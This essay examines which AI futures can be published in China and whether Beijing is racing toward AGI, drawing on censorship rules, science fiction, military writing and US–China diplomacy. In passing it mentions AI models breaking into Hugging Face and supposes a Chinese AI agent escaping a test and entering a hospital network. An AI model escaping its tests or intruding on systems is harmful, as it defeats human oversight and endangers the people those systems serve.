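Duff thinks that Chinese and Western participants in talks on AI can now skip the basic explanations and move sooner to practical measures. Duff is probably right about loss of control. But if an American diplomat mentions the theft of Agent-2, a Chinese counterpart who knows the story only from AI Era won't have heard of it.

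## Which AI futures cannot be published in China?

The Chinese government publishes no list of forbidden AI plots. Its rules on books, films and websites are mostly about politics, morals and public order, so the risk in publishing an AI story comes from what it implies about the Party, its leaders or the country's unity. Publishers, producers and platform staff, like the editors who cut China out of *AI 2027*, are usually the first to apply the rules. They have more to lose from approving a politically risky story than from rejecting a harmless one.

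### Three readers for every book

The State Council's Regulations on the Administration of Publications allow only licensed publishers to issue books. The regulations also forbid content that opposes the constitution's basic principles, damages national unity or harms the country's honour and interests. Under the constitution, Party leadership is the defining feature of Chinese socialism, so a cautious editor could decide that a novel in which an AI replaces the Party opposes its basic principles.

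China's 1997 rules on book quality require three people at the publishing house to read each manuscript: an editor, a senior colleague and the editor-in-chief or an equivalent. Publishers must also notify the authorities before they publish a book on a "major topic", such as past and present leaders or the Cultural Revolution.

Suppose a publisher expects to earn 100,000 yuan from a novel about an AI that drafts papers for the Politburo and begins choosing which officials to promote. The editor-in-chief sees a 1% chance that the novel will get the company suspended, which would cost it 20 million yuan. The expected loss of 200,000 yuan is twice the expected earnings, so the publisher rejects the novel, even though it would very probably have caused no trouble. No official has read the novel, and there is no record of a ban.

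### Film permits and the 2020 guidance

The Film Industry Promotion Law, in force since 2017, gives officials a more direct role. Producers file an outline before shooting, and the full script if the film touches on subjects such as national security or diplomacy. Officials then review the finished film. Without their permit, nobody may show it in a cinema, put it online or enter it in a festival.

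Television regulators have sometimes objected to a whole genre. The Los Angeles Times' *Cultural Exchange* (2012) reports that in March 2011 they all but banned time-travel dramas, which they accused of promoting "feudalism, superstition, fatalism and reincarnation".

Science fiction films, by contrast, have had official encouragement. In August 2020, the China Film Administration, which belongs to the Party's publicity department, and a national association of scientists issued "Several Opinions on Promoting the Development of Science Fiction Films". According to Boing Boing (2020), film-makers' top priority is to study and implement Xi Jinping Thought. They should also highlight Chinese values, build on Chinese culture and aesthetics, spread scientific thinking and celebrate the spirit of scientists. Cartoon Brew described the document as official approval for the genre and for China's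 visual effects companies.

The agencies wanted more successes like *The Wandering Earth*, then the third-highest-grossing film in China. Some experts doubted whether state initiatives could produce better science fiction, according to *China's authorities have new ideas for science fiction films with Chinese characteristics* (Shen, 2020).

A film can include a dangerous AI and still meet these aims. In *The Wandering Earth II*, which opened less than three years later, a computer recommends destroying humanity. A film in which careless Chinese scientists build such a machine and nobody manages to stop it would be harder to reconcile with the aims, though it might teach its audience more about AI safety.

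### Platforms and the campaign against pessimism

The main rules online are the Cyberspace Administration's Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, in force since March 2020. They make platforms responsible for policing what users post, with penalties ranging from a warning to closing an account. Besides illegal content, the provisions cover "bad" (不良) content. That category ends with a catch-all for anything else that harms the online environment, so the regulator can pursue a new target without a new law.

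Platforms have good reason to moderate content strictly. Dawn's *China says combating ‘malicious’ content in 2-month social media crackdown* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the authorities announced penalties against three popular platforms for neglecting content management.

On 22 September, the regulator began a two-month campaign against the "malicious incitement of negative emotions". The campaign had four targets, according to the Jamestown Foundation: extreme antagonism between groups, fear and anxiety, online violence and hostility, and excessive pessimism. Inspectors were to check trending topics, recommendations and users' comments, according to Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments*.

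The examples of pessimism that China's Cyberspace Administration targeted were mostly about everyday life. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) mentions family trauma, cheating men and mockery of "bizarre bosses". The New York Times' *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics* quotes the regulator's example of a defeatist idea, "hard work is useless". The China Media Project asked how anyone would tell ordinary negativity from incitement.

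Global Voices reports that the video platforms Douyin and Bilibili removed creators who promoted "lying flat" (doing no more work than necessary) for unspecified violations. Index on Censorship describes action against three prominent influencers around the same time.

A moderator could easily apply these categories to a post such as "AI will take your job by 2030, so don't bother studying", which spreads anxiety and implies that hard work is useless. But that isn't evidence that anyone has deleted such a post, and unemployment caused by AI is clearly a permitted subject. Even the Five-Year Plan mentions it, and in *现实的引力与想象的边界*, a March 2026 discussion printed in a state-backed journal, Liu Cixin said that AI could gradually take over much or even most of what people do, including important decisions. A post's tone, and whether it blames the government, probably matter more than its forecast.

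### *China 2185*

Liu's first novel, *China 2185*, is the most famous Chinese story about digital minds that was never published as a book. It opens at night in Tiananmen Square, where a young engineer bribes the watchman at Mao Zedong's mausoleum with a bottle of liquor and scans Mao's brain molecule by molecule. He has already scanned five other dead brains and wants to know what happens when a computer runs them.

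*After 1989* (Song, 2015) describes how one of the minds copies itself millions of times and founds a "Huaxia Republic" inside the network, using an ancient name for China. The uprising paralyses the real government, which shuts down the whole internet. By then the republic has lasted 850 years by its own clock but two hours by everyone else's, so its citizens live about 3.7 million times faster than people outside. The rebel turns out to be an unknown old man, not Mao. At the end, Mao's digital ghost calmly tells China's young female leader that immortality is the same as death.

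These minds are copies of people, not trained as AIs. The plot still contains self-replication, a conflict too fast for humans to follow, and an emergency shutdown that works only because the government can turn off everything at once.

Even the novel's date is uncertain. Song writes that Liu began it in February 1989. The University of Zurich's *A translation of the prologue from „China 2185“ by Liu Cixin* (2019) says he started in 1985 and finished two months before the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. On either account, he can't have written it in response to the crackdown.

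The novel has circulated online but never in print. The obvious explanation is political, since a story about a resurrected Mao and a popular uprising would have been very hard to publish after June 1989, but this is an inference. Neither Song nor the Zurich introduction cites a ban or a publisher's rejection, and Liu was then an unknown engineer writing in a genre that had barely recovered from the 1983 campaign. His later fame strengthens the political explanation, because almost any publisher would now profit from an unpublished Liu Cixin novel, though he may not want his first attempt published.

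### *2066: Red Star over America*

Han Song's novel looks just as risky, but two mainland publishers have published it. Han works for Xinhua, the state news agency. In the novel's 2066, China dominates the world and an AI called Amando runs Chinese life. According to Guder's *Chinesische Dystopien auf amerikanischem Boden*, everyone connects to Amando through a processor at the back of the head, and it has taken over most of their thinking. Experts in the novel warn that it has developed its own consciousness, which may not be friendly.

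The narrator, Tang Long, is a 16-year-old champion of the board game Go. *Social criticism in Han Song's science fiction* (Tempelaar, 2018) explains that Amando chose this career for him based on his DNA, and that the government assigned him his parents. There is no crime or divorce. People live to 120 and then choose euthanasia to spare the nation the expense. The country no longer needs a police state because nobody wants to disobey.

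Tang travels with the national team to a bankrupt America. Terrorists blow up New York's sea defences, and Amando fails. Officials in Beijing wonder whether hackers attacked Amando or it caused its own failure. An old man later tells Tang that it destroyed itself. Tang spends months wandering through an American civil war that ends in nuclear explosions.

A Heilongjiang publisher released the novel in 2000, and a Shanghai publisher reissued it in 2012. Han told Tempelaar that the revisions were small. So a Chinese writer can publish a story in which an AI controls the whole Chinese population and then collapses.

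But almost all of the suffering happens in America. Tempelaar notes that Han says almost nothing about how China copes without Amando, although losing it should have been a catastrophe for people who had lived mostly inside it. A Chinese officer just tells Tang that things at home are excellent. The officer's marines come from the "special administrative region" of Taiwan, so Taiwan is already under Beijing's rule when the story begins.

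In another of Han's stories, "My Homeland Does Not Dream", the Chinese population is drugged and works in its sleep to meet growth targets. The Los Angeles Times describes this story and most of his novels as banned, while ChinaFile's *Healthy Words* says only that much of his work isn't published in China. Both stories are about Chinese people who have lost their freedom without noticing. The one sold in China is set far in the future, with a machine in charge and America in ruins, and any of these details might have helped it get published.

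### Set it in New York

Ma Boyong's "The City of Silence" appeared in China's leading science fiction magazine in 2005. It depicts an authoritarian state where people live almost entirely online and may use only words from a shrinking approved list. The story is set in "New York", but SF Encyclopedia's *Ma Boyong* points out that this New York has dust storms, which suggests Beijing. Chinese authors can also write alternate history, which Li argues in *A Cautionary View of Rhetoric about China's Imagined Future* lets them criticise contemporary politics tactfully.

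Unflattering stories about China don't always have to be set elsewhere or far in the future to be published there. Han's "Regenerated Bricks", which a Chinese magazine printed in 2010, is set in China and close to the present. It begins with the Sichuan earthquake of 2008. Builders mix rubble with human remains to make intelligent bricks, which become a triumph for the "China Model" and go into space still whispering with the voices of the dead.

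Foreign readers can also find too much hidden dissent in Chinese fiction. Ken Liu, who translates Chinese science fiction, warns in Macmillan's *China Dreams* against treating "The City of Silence" as a simple attack on Chinese censorship.

### The Chengdu Hugo Awards

Foreigners can censor themselves for China too. The World Science Fiction Convention, whose members vote for the Hugo Awards, met in Chengdu in October 2023. Three months later, the organisers published statistics showing that they had ruled four nominees "not eligible" despite enough nominations to reach the final ballot: R. F. Kuang's novel *Babel*, an episode of the television series *The Sandman*, the fan writer Paul Weimer and the novelist Xiran Jay Zhao.

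*The 2023 Hugo Awards* (Barkley and Sanford, 2024) published leaked emails in which American and Canadian administrators vetted the nominees. Dave McCarty, who ran the awards, asked them to flag anything politically sensitive in China. When one administrator asked for details, his best guidance was "mentions of Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, negatives of China". An administrator flagged *Babel* without having read it. Weimer, another nominee, was flagged partly for visiting Tibet, but he had actually been to Nepal.

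The vetters passed their notes to the convention's chairs and administrators, who made the decisions. Diane Lacey, who leaked the emails, told Barkley and Sanford that she didn't know whether the pressure came from the government or from business, but suspected business. Companies signed deals worth about $1.09 billion during the convention. A post attributed to the Party's propaganda department in Sichuan described three groups checking 1,512 works, but it was deleted and has not been authenticated. Salon (2024) reports that the awards' trademark holder later censured McCarty and two other committee members, Ben Yalow and Shi Chen.

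None of the vetters' quoted concerns was about AI, but the affair is relevant because people who faced little personal danger and didn't know the rules still excluded work that a Chinese official might never have noticed. Chinese editors know the rules better but face much greater risk.

### What appears, and what doesn't

The table sorts AI futures by how freely they circulate in mainland China.

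| Future | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI threatens human survival | Published freely | Evidence: *The Wandering Earth* films, Qiushi |
| AI takes over most work and many decisions | Published freely | Evidence: Liu Cixin's remarks in 2026 |
| AI runs every life in China | Published, with a distant date and the disaster abroad | Evidence that Han's novel appeared; inference that the setting helped |
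| The state reduces online speech to approved words | Published, set in "New York" | Evidence that Ma's story appeared; inference that the setting helped |
| Digital minds rebel against China's government | Online only | Evidence for *China 2185*; inference about the reason |
| Opponents use AI to bring down the Party | Apparently absent from print | Inference from the publishing rules |
| AI decides who succeeds China's leader | Apparently absent from print | Inference from the rules on leaders |
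| AI fights a war over Taiwan | Apparently absent from mainstream print | Inference from the rule on national unity |

The last three rows are the least certain, because China has an enormous amount of online fiction and a single obscure novel could prove any of them wrong. Whether a story about a war over Taiwan can be published probably depends on who wins and who is to blame, since Zhihu users could openly call for Beijing to take the island. A story in which a Chinese military AI starts the war by mistake would be much riskier to publish.

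Some of the futures missing from formal publishing appear on social media. ChinaFile describes an anonymous satire posted there in which the state loses control of its own AI. An upgrade to China's internet filter becomes self-aware and deletes more and more words, and a new national ministry fails to stop it. By 2025, the only term left online is "sensitive word". The author needed no book number or film permit to post the story.

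### Why silence proves little

If nobody in China can publish a novel about AI ending Party rule, the absence of such novels doesn't show what writers privately expect. No such novels would appear whether 40 out of 100 science fiction writers expected AI to end Party rule or none did. Their absence is also weak evidence that Chinese writers trust the Party to control AI.

Writers and fans also stay silent for reasons other than state pressure. In his 2022 essay *站在新起點上的「中托邦」*, Han Song recalls telling an Australian scholar that the obstacles to Chinese science fiction were both political and commercial. After the Hugo affair, Chinese fans refused to speak to Barkley and Sanford even anonymously. An intermediary who knew the fans thought they feared officials less than being shut out by other fans or seeing their community destroyed.

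Comparing two versions of one text is more informative than trying to count unpublished books. Song found that the online version of Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* opens with Red Guards humiliating a physicist during the Cultural Revolution. In the printed book, that scene comes later and Mao's name is gone. When Ken Liu suggested moving the scene back to the beginning for the English translation, Liu Cixin agreed at once, saying "That is how I wanted it originally!", according to Ohio State University's *Ken Liu on Chinese sci-fi*.

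## Is there a Chinese version of the race narrative?

Americans who describe a race to superintelligence usually make four claims at once:

- **Two main contestants:** The United States and China are so far ahead that no other country can win.
- **A finish line:** The contest ends when one of them builds AGI or superintelligence.
- **A decisive prize:** The winner gains a lead that the loser can never close.
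- **No time to slow down:** Whoever pauses, even for safety, will probably lose.

People can believe some parts of the race narrative without the others. Two carmakers, for example, may compete for decades, each afraid to slow down, without expecting a finish line or a permanent victory. The finish line and the decisive prize are the most dangerous parts, because they can make it seem reasonable to risk a catastrophe in order to come first.

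### The case that Beijing isn't racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's leaders were directing an effort to build AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". They think some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating. They compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Such lobbying helps explain why the story spread, but it doesn't show that the story is false, because a company can also profit from a real threat.

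Kyle Chan writes that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and that nobody "won" the internet. At the Tsinghua conference in early 2026, another speaker, Yang Qiang, recalled that the internet began in the United States but that China caught up and led in consumer applications such as WeChat. If China can always catch up, it loses some profit and prestige by coming second, but not its independence. This reasoning holds only if the leader can't use its technology to stop the follower, which might not be true of superintelligence.

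Chan also proposes three signs that would show China had begun to race: Beijing importing as many advanced Nvidia chips as possible, taking over companies' data centres to pool their computing power, and pushing developers to keep their best models closed. He found none of these in February 2026, when Beijing was limiting chip imports to support domestic chipmakers, connecting scattered data centres only gradually, and promoting open models.

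The evidence about chips is ambiguous, because a government that expected a 15-year race might sensibly give up some speed now to build its own chip industry. The evidence does, however, count against a sprint to reach AGI by 2027 or 2028.

### Open models and WAICO

Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 is the main official statement of an alternative to racing. He presented AI as a public good that countries should share. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, the researcher Kristy Loke argues that openness was central to the speech, and that Beijing therefore implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

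The day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries. Graylin thinks China does want to compete with Western-led institutions through WAICO, but that its actual programme of training and shared computing closely matches what the United Nations wants. Unlike a race, this kind of competition for influence has no end point.

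China's open models are harder to reconcile with a race. A government that expected the best AI to bring permanent dominance would be foolish to let its companies give their models away, even to American users. According to The Straits Times, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Z.ai, because more restricted American models had proved less useful.

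However, openness also suits a country that is behind, because it attracts users and outside improvements. Chinese developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and Graylin thinks their openness has more to do with business than politics. Company leaders told him only that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models. Companies could also publish their current models while keeping a much more powerful one secret. The policy is good evidence that Beijing doesn't consider existing models decisive, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with superintelligence.

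### The *PLA Daily* essay and other signs of a race

Official Chinese texts describe AI as a contest between powerful countries. The State Council's 2017 plan calls AI a new focus of international competition and aims for a first-mover advantage, and the 2026 Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead. Neither document names an invention that would end the competition.

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, goes further and reads the plan's "first-mover advantage" as an ever-widening lead. Such a lead would amount to a decisive prize, but the plan itself doesn't describe one. CSET's studies of Chinese research are more useful here, because they show scientists pursuing AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems as well as language models. If one of these alternatives to language models worked, it might need fewer Nvidia chips, so Beijing could pursue AGI seriously without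 showing the first of Chan's signs.

The best evidence of race-like thinking comes from the military. On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' official newspaper, published an essay on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University. Hu has held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu give the Chinese term once and then use the English abbreviation "AGI", which largely avoids the translation dispute.

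Many people, they write, expect AI only to improve existing weapons. They consider AGI entirely different because it would also speed up science and technology. They then describe how it could make war more likely:

1. AGI makes attacking easier than defending.
2. The best defence is therefore to strike first.
3. Each country knows that the other has the same incentive, so both become more nervous and more likely to attack.

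Suppose two countries each have AGI that could disable the other's air defences within ten minutes. Neither wants a war, but a general who sees unusual activity on the other side's networks has only ten minutes to decide whether it is an attack. Waiting is the safer choice unless the activity is an attack, in which case waiting would be disastrous.

Rong and Hu conclude that China must study AGI to avoid falling behind, and must guard against an adversary using it in a surprise attack. An editor's afterword adds that nobody can halt technological development. These passages support the claim that there is no time to slow down, and they come close to describing AGI as a decisive prize.

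But much of the essay undermines the race narrative. Rong and Hu expect the arms race to extend beyond two countries, because cheap AGI-enabled weapons would draw in small and medium-sized ones. They doubt that AGI would be an ultimate deterrent, partly because a country might not dare to let it fire weapons. They also ask whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and insist that AI must remain under human control. In the American narrative, the main danger is usually that the other country gets AGI, but Rong and Hu also fear what their own country's AGI might do.

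The essay appeared on page seven, in a forum for military debate, so it isn't doctrine. Later Chinese military writing turned to practical matters such as buying equipment and using DeepSeek's models, with no visible follow-up on AGI. Still, the essay shows that at least two well-placed military academics were thinking seriously about AGI by early 2025.

### What outsiders can't see

Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledges that he could not see into China's defence sector. This is a serious gap, because any secret AGI programme would probably be there. Chan doubts that one exists, partly because a government trying to hide its interest in AGI would presumably stop companies from talking about it. But companies could talk freely about commercial AGI while a military laboratory worked in secret.

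China's shortage of computing power is a better reason for doubt. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. A secret programme large enough to overtake the Americans would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them, and those companies' customers would probably notice. A smaller programme that adapted existing models for war would be much easier to hide.

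### Checking the four claims

| Claim | Closest Chinese support | Main evidence against | How common in official texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two main contestants | The 2017 plan's comparison of China with leading countries | WAICO; Rong and Hu's wider arms race | Fairly common |
| A finish line | Alibaba's Eddie Wu calls AGI certain, but only a starting point | The State Council's targets are for adoption | Rare |
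| A decisive prize | Rong and Hu on a surprise attack | Open models; confidence in catching up | Very rare |
| No time to slow down | TC260 calls innovation the "first task" | Zeng Yi's argument for slowing down | Common |

Officials thus share the American urgency, but not the usual American goal of reaching AGI first. They want growth, jobs and protection against falling behind, none of which depends on being first. Many Chinese commentators also feel urgency because they think the United States is trying to hold China back.

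### The containment story

In this rival story, the United States uses its power over chips, companies and international rules to contain China, and warnings about AI safety help to justify this containment. The story became especially prominent after 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that leading AI laboratories must slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

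Two days later, the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The Global Times' best evidence is Amodei's own wording. Its article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counts 12 mentions of China and quotes his claim that the measures could "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

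A plan can slow AI and contain China at the same time. Suppose American and Chinese models score 60 and 50 on a test, and both gain 10 points a year. If American companies agree to gain only 7 points a year and chip controls hold Chinese companies to 4, the scores after three years are 81 and 62. Both countries have slowed, but the American lead has grown from 10 points to 19, so a Chinese official could accept that Amodei is sincere about safety and still reject the plan.

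The newspaper's other arguments are weaker. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) attributes the calls for a slowdown to a desire for market dominance, because the American companies making them are also expanding their computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a fair reason to ask whether the companies will slow down, but it doesn't show that the dangers are invented.

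*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the same newspaper, cites Chinese experts who think that both sides of the American debate over slowing AI aim to contain China. US House Speaker Mike Johnson gave them some support by arguing that a moratorium would lose the competitive edge to China. But if both positions count as containment, no American policy on the pace of AI could disprove the experts' claim.

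The Global Times also argued against American restrictions by claiming that shutting China out of global AI innovation would make loss of control more likely (quoted in Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*, 2026). This could be true if Chinese developers missed out on foreign safety research. But restricting chips might also make loss of control less likely in the short term, by delaying the most capable Chinese models.

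The foreign ministry's reply was milder than a tabloid editorial and carries more authority. It warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In the same article, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia describes AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't jeopardise after years of narrowing the gap. But the researcher Gabriel Wagner sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume, because TC260's new framework covers several of the same dangers. Beijing objected to who would set the pace and who would benefit, while its own experts were writing about similar risks.

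The containment story can have the same effect as the race narrative. An American who fears losing to China has a reason not to slow AI development, and so does a Chinese official who fears American control, even if that official doesn't believe in superintelligence.

### Export controls in both directions

American restrictions make the containment story easy to believe. In 2018, within weeks of American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE, Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain core technologies by buying them or begging for them. Chinese contacts told Graylin in July 2026 that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as their main grievance. They described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the best foreign ones, so Chinese companies still train leading models largely on Nvidia-class hardware through partners abroad. Amodei's proposal on remote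 access would block that route.

The US government hasn't been consistent, though. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to let China buy chips that could help it build superintelligence if it were convinced that the first country to do so would dominate the world.

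China has begun to consider restrictions of its own. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing might limit foreign access to the country's most capable models, including unreleased ones. In October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It also exempts technology that developers have already released as open source.

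Graylin had noted before the October proposal that such controls could mean Beijing was adopting the methods it condemns. The controls are also a small step towards closing Chinese models, which Chan considers one sign of a race. They are weaker evidence of a race because of the exemption, and because the commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

### What Trump and Xi said about AI

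Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the May meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI and a new label for the relationship, shortened to "constructive strategic stability".

The fullest Chinese record of a conversation about AI comes from the White House talks on 24 September. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, quotes the foreign ministry's account, in which Xi said that China and the United States might compete but could "cooperate even more". Xi proposed that they continue their dialogue, discuss AI's risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its misuse. Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) adds that he wanted them to use their respective strengths instead of guarding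 against each other.

According to the Chinese account, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. But in a post hours before the meeting, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic, that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Two days earlier, he had told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. The White House had not published its own account of the talks by the following morning.

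CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to establish a channel for handling AI-related incidents, although the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese account of the talks uses "AI" throughout, even in Trump's remarks.

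At the Shanghai conference in July, Graylin had heard a proposal similar to the channel. It was modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which helped the American and Soviet navies avoid dangerous encounters while they remained adversaries. For AI, the two countries might agree on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it. If a Chinese AI agent escaped a test and entered an American hospital's network, a quick warning could stop officials from mistaking the intrusion for an attack. Such a channel would be useful even if both countries kept competing. Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that Washington would honour an agreement.

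After the September visit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, came close to directly rejecting the idea of a decisive prize. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he says that fairness means avoiding zero-sum games and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". He was describing the whole relationship, not just AI, and China has an obvious interest in this principle because it has fewer chips than the United States. Little is known about the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after the Shenzhen meeting in November.

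### Could talk of a race start one?

Rendall and colleagues think that China isn't visibly racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the American narrative takes hold. This could happen without either side lying. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. If Congress funded one in 2027, a Chinese planner might see only a 5% chance that it would bring lasting American dominance, yet recommend a matching programme because the loss would be so great. American officials would then cite the Chinese programme as proof that they had been right all along.

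Both governments would also have less time for safety. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. In September 2026, China's deputy representative to the United Nations, Sun Lei, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

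So far, American pressure seems to have pushed Beijing mostly towards self-reliance. Beijing answered chip controls by supporting domestic chipmakers, even when that meant buying fewer Nvidia chips. This response to containment probably slows Chinese AI in the short term, but it could prepare China for a later race by making its companies less dependent on American suppliers.

Each of Chan's three signs could have an innocent explanation. A company might close a model to make more money or to stop criminals from using it. The state already owns part of DeepSeek, but Graylin describes the company as a national champion without a conventional business model, so the state's stake may be ordinary industrial policy. Several changes within a few months would be more convincing, for example if the government pooled companies' computing power, imported every chip it could get and closed the best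 models. If officials also began to describe AGI as a prize that only one country could win, and cited an American programme to justify these steps, that would be good evidence that the narrative had helped to cause the race.

A sudden halt in publishing could also be a sign. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Chinese AI researchers still publish a great deal, including DeepSeek's account of how it trains agents. If the leading laboratories all stopped publishing such work in the same year, foreign governments would have reason to worry, even if Chinese officials still called AI a public good in every speech.
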